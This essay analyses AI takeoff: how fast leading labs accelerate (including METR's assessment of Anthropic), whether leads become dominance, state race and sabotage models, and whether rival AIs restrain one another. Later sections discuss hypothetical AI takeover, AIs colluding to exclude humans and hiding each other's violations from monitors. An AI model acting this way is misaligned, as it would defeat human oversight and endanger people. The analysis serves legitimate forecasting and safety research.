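Growth could also keep accelerating. In a simple form of *hyperbolic* growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Capability is then proportional to $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the time left until the formula gives an infinite result. Real growth would have to slow down before then. When the leader has $\tau$ months left, a follower three months behind has $\tau + 3$, so the leader is $1 + 3/\tau$ times as capable.

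| Time left for the leader | Leader's next doubling takes | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 1.25 times |
| 3 months | 6 weeks | 2 times |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 4 times |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 14 times |

The follower always reaches each level of capability exactly three months after the leader. But with a week left, the leader's AI is 14 times as capable as the follower's.

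### How spillover and compute change the gap

Real projects may not follow the same path. Suppose AI doubles the leader's research pace today, when the leader is three months ahead of the follower. The table shows four possibilities for the follower, with the gap measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| What happens to the follower | Distance after six months | Time the follower needs to cover it |
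|---|---|---|
| It keeps its old pace | 9 | 9 months |
| It gets half of the leader's speed-up at once | 6 | 4 months |
| It doubles its pace when it reaches the leader's starting point | 6 | 3 months |
| It doubles its pace at once | 3 | 1.5 months |

So the same acceleration can lengthen the lead, preserve it or shorten it. If the follower gets the full speedup immediately, the distance stays the same but the follower covers it twice as fast. Kokotajlo made this correction to his own argument. If the follower gets only half the benefit, its lag first falls to two months, but after three months it is back to three months and still growing.

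A follower can buy some of this benefit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, and a laboratory without a good one can often use someone else's. But only the owner benefits from an unreleased model, so the longer the leader delays release, the longer it has its best research tool to itself.

Compute limits how much a better tool can add. Suppose half of a project's research time goes on coding and analysis, and half on waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI makes the coding and analysis $m$ times as fast, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

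$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/m}$$

A follower with $m = 6$ would work 1.71 times as fast as before, and a leader with $m = 12$ would work 1.85 times as fast. The leader's AI would be twice as useful, but the leader's research would go only 8% faster than the follower's. Even instant coding could at most double the original pace. A project with more compute could also wait less by running more experiments at once, so in a field limited by experiments, a rival with bigger data centres might gain more than a leader with a better model.

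### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside evidence on how much AI speeds up a frontier project. METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

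METR's team held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. The other data included training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and the company's own estimates of how fast its methods were improving, according to a list from METR that Mowshowitz quotes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

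METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Some staff who worked on the assessment disagreed with the majority's conclusion.

#### The benchmark trend

The main public support for the idea that AI-driven research widens the leader's gap comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other methods give different results.

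| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in Anthropic's private risk report | 1.97 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

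Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's main figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR dated them by the day most employees could use them. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The later models make a lasting change of pace more plausible.

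The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The published benchmark scores therefore don't establish a doubling by themselves, and METR's conclusion rests partly on evidence that it could not publish.

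#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

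Another researcher described a plausible mechanism, saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people voted quickly and productivity at one's own tasks differs from the speed of the whole company. But a twelvefold gain in individual productivity is compatible with a doubling of the company's speed. In the example where half of research time is spent waiting, making coding and analysis twelve times faster speeds up the project 1.85 times.

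AI still mostly assists researchers. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

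METR says the estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR says it could also be too low, if some rates of growth have risen again recently or if further automation is about to speed up research more.

#### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but it says the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

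Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained further in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show others how to go faster.

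If McCandlish is right, Anthropic knows something about speeding up research that at least some rivals don't. That is modest evidence for Kokotajlo's view that a leader can keep secrets even after its announcements. The evidence is only modest because a company has reason to protect details that might help a competitor, even if it suspects that its strongest competitors already know them.

Outsiders also learned about the acceleration late. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that it had already passed two. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying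 that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report, partly for overlooking the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

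METR's independence had limits too. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Whether Anthropic sped up more than its rivals

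An acceleration figure compares a company's progress with its own past, so Anthropic's 1.9 doesn't directly measure the gap between it and OpenAI or Google. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers might suggest that Anthropic has sped up more than the field. But METR says the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

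A slow starting pace would have the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and the field's by 14. If Anthropic's pace were multiplied by 1.9 and the field's by 1.4, Anthropic would now gain 19 points a year and the field 19.6. Anthropic would have accelerated much more but would still be improving slightly more slowly than the field.

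If everyone had instead started at the same pace, then in one year Anthropic would make the progress that used to take 1.9 years, and a typical rival the progress that used to take 1.4 years. The rival would fall behind by what used to be half a year of progress, which would take it a little over four months to make up at its new pace. The public rankings don't show a change of that size between Anthropic and OpenAI, which were level at the end of the summer. But the rankings leave out unreleased models, which are the ones that raised METR's estimate.

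OpenAI seems to have sped up over the same period. Its perplexity figures show much faster progress in the first stage of training since early 2026. They don't show how much of the speedup AI caused, but they make it unlikely that Anthropic accelerated while OpenAI, its closest rival, did not.

### How strong the feedback is

Progress can double in pace without being self-sustaining. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, even if no faster than before, and the company was hiring. A self-sustaining loop would have to continue without such outside help. Whether it could depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next.

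The futurist Ramez Naam, writing on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This would put Yudkowsky's $k$, the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, between 0.1 and 0.2, when it needs to reach 1. Since the loop multiplies total improvements by $1/(1-k)$, it would add only 11% to 25% to those that people and new hardware produce.

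METR's figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration and the rest of the research has reached a steady pace. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI alone would have multiplied it by 1.8, and setting $1/(1-k) = 1.8$ gives $k \approx 0.44$.

| METR's estimate of the acceleration | Part due to AI alone | Implied $k$ | How much stronger the loop must be to reach $k = 1$ |
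|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

Naam's estimate therefore fits the bottom of METR's range but not its central figure. The calculation is crude because it treats all improvements as equal and applies the 80% share to every row, although METR gave that share only as a guess about the present. $k$ could also change, since it would rise as AI took over more tasks and fall as ideas got harder to find.

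#### Diminishing returns

Economists usually describe the second effect with a number $r$, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, compute is fixed, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research a month. Each doubling of quality then needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last, so it takes $2^{1/r - 1}$ times as long. Doublings therefore come faster and growth accelerates if $r$ is above 1, but they slow down and the boost fades if $r$ is below 1.

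Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates $r$ at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling takes 11% less time than the last if $r$ is 1.2, and almost three times as long if it is 0.4. The hyperbolic example with two projects three months apart is an extreme case because it assumes no diminishing returns. Starting from a doubling time of four months, growth in that example reaches its limit in eight months. With an $r$ of 1.2, it would take about 37 months, and a follower three months behind would have most of that time to respond.

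"The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", a July 2026 essay by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes*, discusses a new model of how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself. In such models, much depends on whether extra research labour can replace extra compute. In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this with data from four laboratories, using two reasonable methods. One implied that labour can largely replace compute, but the other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that it can't.

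#### Evidence from research tasks

Naam's scepticism rests partly on OpenAI's data about tasks its researchers gave to AI. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80% of the time would take a person roughly 15 minutes. July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year.

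Benchmarks suggest much greater ability than OpenAI's data does. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take a person three hours. By Epoch's rule of thumb, GPT-5.6 Sol should manage tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long as those in OpenAI's data. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks imply.

He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI's researchers and METR used different tasks. A flat result over seven months might also mean that researchers gave better models harder work of the same length. And the data ends in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Still, the data is direct evidence from inside a leading project, and it suggests that a fully autonomous loop is further away than the benchmarks imply. It has less bearing on METR's result, since AI can speed up research a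 great deal while people still correct it every few minutes.

Kwa (2026) reaches a more optimistic estimate from Anthropic's code output. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, who works at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this means coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Kwa reasons that eight times the code means eight times the research if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, but less if extra code can partly replace other work.

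Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him. Even if each researcher produced more, limited compute would still constrain how much faster the company's models improved.

### Whether several companies are automating research at once

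Anthropic has published the most detailed measure of AI's part in its research. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August.

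OpenAI and Google have published different figures. The table puts them beside Anthropic's.

| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research and development that Claude leads (AL4) | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Anthropic | Share in which AI is at least a collaborator | Over 90% |
| Anthropic | Areas in which AI is fully autonomous (AL5) | None |
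| OpenAI | Length of research tasks that AI completes without help 80% of the time | About 15 minutes, January to July 2026 |
| Google | Share of new code that AI generates | 50%, as reported in 2026 |

These figures can't show who is ahead. A company could have AI lead a quarter of its work and still need to correct the AI often, so Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 15 minutes might describe similar systems. Google's figure covers software across the whole company, and AI research is a small part of that. Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

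The companies' other statements suggest they are at a similar stage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September, claims that the company has an "automated research intern" that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests algorithms, had found a way to cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The saving was small, but Google's AI was already improving its successors' training well before Anthropic's acceleration began. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

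Naam's classification supports this. He thinks AI companies have made real progress on two kinds of self-improvement: using AI to make researchers more productive, and using strong models to help train weaker ones. He hasn't seen clear evidence of more autonomous kinds, although he notes that Alibaba recently made strong claims. If those claims are right, Alibaba, which was five months behind the frontier in September, is also automating its research.

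At least three companies have entered the loop on Ord's broad definition, but none has on Anthropic's strict one. It is therefore unlikely that only one project is speeding up, though some may be gaining much more than others. Companies could also reach the next stage at different times. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, about three months after Todd's second date. But this compares an outsider's extrapolation with a company's goal, and the two milestones may not be equally demanding.

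### What would show the leader's gap growing

A follower taking longer each time to match the leader's earlier results would be clear evidence of a widening gap, for example six weeks for one model, three months for the next and five months for the one after. A wider gap in benchmark points wouldn't be enough, because that gap also grows when every project speeds up equally. At the Epoch frontier's recent rate, a lead of a month and a half equals about 1.75 points. If every project doubled its pace and stayed on the same path, the same lead would equal 3.5 points.

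Similar audits of several companies could detect a difference in pace before it produced a longer lag. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems comparable to what its own risk staff have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their assessments without approval, subject to limited redactions. Suppose they and the evaluators OpenAI has promised to admit found that the two companies, which used to progress at the same pace, were now progressing at 2 times and 1.3 times that pace. Each year the slower company would fall behind by another 0.7 years of progress at the earlier pace, which would take it about six and a half months to make up.

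Evaluators could also measure how much a leader gains from keeping its best model to itself. For example, Anthropic could randomly assign its newest internal model to some research teams and the best publicly available model to the others. If both groups finished similar projects equally fast, rivals could get most of the benefit by buying access to the public model. If the teams with the internal model were twice as fast, and the difference grew with each new model, the internal models would be speeding up the company's research in a way followers couldn't yet match.

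The leader's gap also depends on whether people or AIs make the discoveries. AI now mostly helps people test their own ideas, and rival companies employ people with similar ideas. If one company's AI began making major improvements to model training without human help, while its rivals' AIs still needed frequent correction, the rivals would need both the new methods and an AI that could keep producing them to catch up.

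## Whether a lead could become lasting dominance before rivals respond

A project can be far ahead and still be easy to stop. Its suppliers can withhold chips, its government can take it over, and a hostile state can attack its data centres. The time $T$ that a leader needs to become too strong to stop therefore depends on factories, armies and governments as well as on AI research, and could be much longer than the takeoff.

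### How an economic lead could feed itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks whether an early lead in AGI could become permanent through economic growth alone. He defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a situation in which the leader's gains keep widening the gap, so the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. He leaves open whether this would also bring military or political power.

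His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them: the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI is worth deploying more widely, and wider deployment provides experience that improves the AI. The extra income pays for more hardware, which allows more deployment. Meanwhile the follower imitates the leader, the leader's markets fill up, and its hardware advantage wears off.

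If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, the gaps in quality ($x$) and deployment ($z$) change at the rates

$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \dot{z} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

A negative $\lambda$ means that a gap tends to close by itself. The number $\beta$ measures how much deployment improves the AI, and $\rho$ how much better AI increases deployment. Even if both $\lambda$s are negative, the gaps grow if

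$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

For example, suppose each gap would close at 20% a year if nothing widened it, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the gaps eventually halve about every seven years. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09, and the gaps eventually double about every seven years. Sytsma measures gaps in logarithms, so if the gap doubles, a leader whose AI was twice as good now has AI four times as good. If $\lambda_x$ is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's research faster than the follower can copy it, and the gap grows however weak the other feedbacks are.

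A hardware shortage slows the leader's deployment but doesn't always help the follower, because a leader that spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres can ease its own shortage while the follower remains short of hardware.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the conditions favoured convergence. In about half, the leader's income was 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open that gap. A leader that then put a tenth of its income into hardware would spend as much on it in one year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten.

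The length of the head start had little effect on whether the gap grew. When investment responded quickly to profits, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%, but the share that converged stayed at about 20%. In this model, strong enough feedback can make a lead of a few months permanent, and a two-year lead can disappear if the feedback is weak.

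These shares depend on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. He drew $\lambda_x$ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, which means that in about five eighths of the runs he assumed from the start that a lead in AI quality would reinforce itself. Separating the runs by this assumption is more informative.

| Is the lead in AI quality self-reinforcing? | Approximate number of runs | Runs with a 100-fold gap |
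|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2,500 | 1,942 (78%) |
| No | 1,500 | 82 (5%) |

Extreme dominance is therefore common in the model mainly when the AI-research loop favours the leader. The upper limit of 0.50 is also weakly supported. Sytsma bases it on an estimate of how fast automated research might widen the gap each year, but $\lambda_x$ measures how much a larger gap adds to its own growth. The two are equal only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

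Even the runs with a self-reinforcing lead took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap. If $T$ were ten years, every project within six months of the frontier would be a near rival. But the follower may have no good options left long before the gap is that large. Sytsma tested responses that began once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. The strongest response combined limits on the leader's chips and supply chains with measures to slow its research. It prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without a self-reinforcing lead, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Merely discouraging other countries from adopting the leader's AI prevented it in 19% of the cases without a self-reinforcing lead and less than 1% of those with one.

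### The military version

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and time to dig in, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

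He thinks a lead of months might be enough in a rapid takeoff, because the leader could have strongly superhuman AI while the follower's was still at roughly human level. The leader might then use superhuman hacking to shut down the follower's armed forces before building many new weapons.

The Gulf War is better evidence than Kokotajlo's imagined battles between armies of different decades, because it happened. But before the 100-hour ground attack, the coalition spent more than five months assembling its forces and over five weeks bombing Iraq. It also fought with weapons that its factories had already built. Iraq's government survived for another 12 years, even though it had no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally.

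#### Factories

An AI could design a weapon in an afternoon, but building enough copies to win a war could still take years. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 15 months to 5.5 years for a data centre. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build more robot factories and the economy to grow by tens of percent a year. Even at 30% a year, an economy would take about eight years to grow eightfold.

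Hacking avoids this delay, so a leader's first decisive weapon would probably be software. The effects of an attack might last only until the victim repaired or disconnected its systems. To gain lasting control, the leader would still need physical force, such as drones or soldiers, or a credible threat.

#### Nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of 300 missiles, as an early sign of what good defences can do.

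The same success rate against 300 nuclear warheads would let three through. A leader planning a first strike would therefore need a nearly perfect defence, and would have to trust it without a realistic test. A rival that saw such a defence coming could also threaten to attack while its weapons could still get through. Nuclear deterrents would probably make $T$ much longer for a leader that intended conquest, but they would do little to stop one that outgrew everyone else without attacking.

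### Whether others could respond in time

In 2008 Hanson suggested that the world might notice a two-year takeoff halfway through, while Yudkowsky thought a project could keep it secret.

If others notice the takeoff after $v$ months and need $r$ months to stop it, they succeed only if

$$v + r < T$$

In Hanson's case, $v$ is 12 and $T$ is 24, so the world has 12 months to act. If the project stays hidden for 21 months, the world has three months to act.

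The Manhattan Project is evidence for both men's views. It stayed secret from the public for about three years, but Soviet spies worked inside it. An AI project might similarly stay hidden from newspapers and legislators while a rival state followed its progress.

Recent experience suggests that the public can be slow to notice when an AI developer speeds up. In November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled since October 2025. Foreign intelligence services may have known sooner, and a much faster acceleration would be harder to miss. But if a takeoff lasted only a year, a year's delay would leave rivals no time to respond.

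#### The leader's own government

If the leader is a company, its own government may be the first to act. It can send police to the company's offices and switch off a data centre without crossing a border. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a firm in private hands. A takeover would end the company's independence but pass its lead to the state. So a company probably needs either secrecy or political protection to become dominant, while a state project needs neither at home.

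#### Alliances

Followers can also form alliances. Sytsma's model doesn't include these, but his figures allow a rough estimate of how long one could hold off a leader's dominance. If a leader has five times the income of each follower, an alliance of five equal followers can match it. If the leader then keeps growing 26 percentage points faster, it will have five times the alliance's income about seven years later. Forming the alliance early helps only if its members can use those seven years to slow the leader or speed up their own growth.

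Allies can pool money and chips more easily than ability. Five states with the same second-rate AI can run five times as many copies of it, but those copies may still fail at problems that the leader's AI can solve. An alliance is more useful if it controls something the leader must buy. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. A leader that could not replace these suppliers would remain vulnerable to them even if it had superior AI.

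### When states race and when they hold back

States might also respond before anyone has a decisive lead. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two equal states that each choose a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets a benefit $A$, and the other gets $B$. If either state accelerates, both lose $c$, which represents the risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the slower state finishes first with probability $x$, which is below one half.

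Accelerating against a cautious rival is worthwhile if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

If $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is 0.2, the left-hand side is 24. The table gives one state's expected payoff for a cost below 24 and for a cost above it.

| What the state and its rival do | Payoff if $c$ is 10 | Payoff if $c$ is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| The state accelerates alone | 74 | 54 |
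| The rival accelerates alone | 26 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

A cost of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma, while a cost of 30 produces the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described, in which each state would still accelerate if its rival did. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint then depends on whether each state can verify what the other is doing.

In the model, states always match an accelerating rival, partly because one reckless state creates the full risk of catastrophe and a second adds nothing to it. If a second racing state made catastrophe much more likely, holding back could be the better response.

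The benefit of winning, $A - B$, depends on whether a lead lasts. If the loser could soon catch up and $B$ were 80, the left-hand side would fall from 24 to 6, and a cost of 10 would be enough to make restraint stable. A government that believes a two-month lead would be permanent therefore has a much stronger reason to race than one that expects the loser to catch up, regardless of which is right.

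Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that continues in rounds until someone builds AGI. Let $p$ be the chance that nobody does so in a given round. If states commit to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\big[(0.5-x)(A-B) - c\big] < C - F$$

where $C$ is what a state earns in each round if both hold back and $F$ is what it earns by accelerating alone. In the example with a cost of 10, the bracket equals 14. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, holding back must earn about 1.6 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 14 more. Unless the states see the risk as large enough to outweigh the prize, restraint becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer.

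Aschenbrenner accepts this pessimistic case. He calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful because a state could too easily break out of it by starting its own intelligence explosion. He wants the United States and its allies to build a lead long enough that they can use part of it for safety, for instance by pausing for six months. A two-month lead would be too short for that. His argument implies that close rivals make a takeoff more dangerous, but the lead he wants could also provoke the kind of Chinese attack that Katzke and Futerman warn about.

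#### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such attempt. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could start with cyberattacks on a rival's training runs and, if those failed, physically attack its data centres.

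In the RAND race model, a credible threat of sabotage would make acceleration less likely to succeed. If the threat cut the accelerating state's chance of finishing first from 80% to 60%, the left-hand side of the condition would fall from 24 to 8. Restraint would then become stable at a cost of 10, with the prize and the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

The threat of sabotage works only if the rival can recognise a takeoff early. Satellites can spot new data centres but not a better algorithm running in existing ones. A state might also attack an ordinary training run by mistake, or wait until the leader's AI could protect its own sites. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could also start the war the threat was supposed to prevent. Sabotage is therefore a more plausible way to stop a takeoff that lasts a year or more in a few large, well-known buildings than one that lasts weeks.

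### Whether rival AIs would protect people

If several AIs go through takeoff together, they might restrain one another. One project's AI could detect another's cyberattacks, expose faults in its products or help governments defend themselves. Whether this makes people safer depends on whether one good AI can stop a bad one.

Suppose each AI independently has a 30% chance of having dangerous goals. If one safe AI can protect everyone, disaster requires every AI to be dangerous. If defence is so hard that one dangerous AI can cause a disaster, each additional AI adds risk.

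| Number of AIs | Disaster if one safe AI is enough to protect everyone | Disaster if one dangerous AI is enough to cause it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 83% |

The AIs' flaws are unlikely to be independent, because projects that copy one another's methods or train on one another's outputs may copy the same mistakes. If either all the AIs have the flaw or none does, the risk is 30% in every row. Spillover keeps rivals close, but it also makes their AIs less useful as checks on one another.

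#### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks advanced AIs could agree among themselves and leave people out. In his discussion with Hanson of "Total Tech Wars", he imagines an AI with goals unlike ours that has just gained a decisive lead. He gives it an illustrative payoff of 10 for trading with people and 1,000 for taking over the universe, so it takes over. By the same arithmetic, five AIs that divided everything equally would get 200 each, still far more than the 10 from trading with people.

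Rival AIs would need a way to trust one another. Yudkowsky suggests that they could make binding agreements by examining one another's source code or constantly monitoring one another. He adds in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" that people couldn't take part, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

AIs might struggle to tell what their rivals want by reading one another's code, though, because a current AI's behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers whose meaning researchers only partly understand. An AI that expected a poor share could also report the others' plan to people in return for better treatment. This would be most attractive while people still controlled the chips, electricity and courts, so rival AIs are more likely to protect people early in a takeoff than at the end.

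Hanson is hopeful for a different reason. He points out that most conflicts in modern societies happen "within systems of peace and property", and that winners seldom hurt others much by spending what they have won. If AIs relied on the same laws as people to keep peace among themselves, they would put their own property at risk by taking people's. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that AIs could write new rules that protected only AIs. Who is right depends on whether AIs develop within human institutions for long enough to need those institutions.

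Yudkowsky doesn't think a balance of power among AIs would be a good outcome, even if it kept the peace. In "Singletons Rule OK", he argues that many agents able to attack one another would waste enormous resources on defence, and that nobody could stop one of them from torturing the minds under its control. He would accept a world in which no AI could take over by itself, but only if they were all subject to some shared authority, such as a constitution that a majority could change.

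### What would settle how long a lead must last

Sytsma recommends tracking how fast deployment grows, how much of the gains go into hardware, and how much the AI learns from use. Past lags offer a first check on his model. If $\lambda_x$ had been 0.50 since early 2023, gaps in AI quality would have doubled about every 17 months, or faster with the other feedbacks. Chinese models' lag has varied between 4 and 14 months, and was back at 4 in July 2026. That is evidence against strong self-reinforcement so far, but AI has only recently begun to do much of the research. A lag that kept growing through 2027, despite similar access to chips, would support the upper half of Sytsma's range.

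Claims about military dominance need different tests. A government could let a new AI attack a copy of its own military network and measure how long the defenders took to restore it. If they recovered in two days, hacking alone would be unlikely to give a leader lasting dominance. A navy could use the newest AI to search for its own submarines. Arms manufacturers could record how long they take to get from a finished drone design to the ten-thousandth working drone, and whether AI is shortening that time.

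Researchers could also test whether AIs from different companies restrain one another. They could assign one to monitor another, offer both a reward for hiding a violation, and repeat the test with each new generation. If more capable AIs reported fewer violations, that would suggest that having several AIs offers less protection as they improve.

The response time, $v + r$, is the easiest number to improve. Governments could run drills in which a company secretly simulates the start of a takeoff and officials must detect it and decide how to respond. If officials took four months to notice and five to act, a leader that needed less than nine months to become unassailable would succeed before they could stop it.
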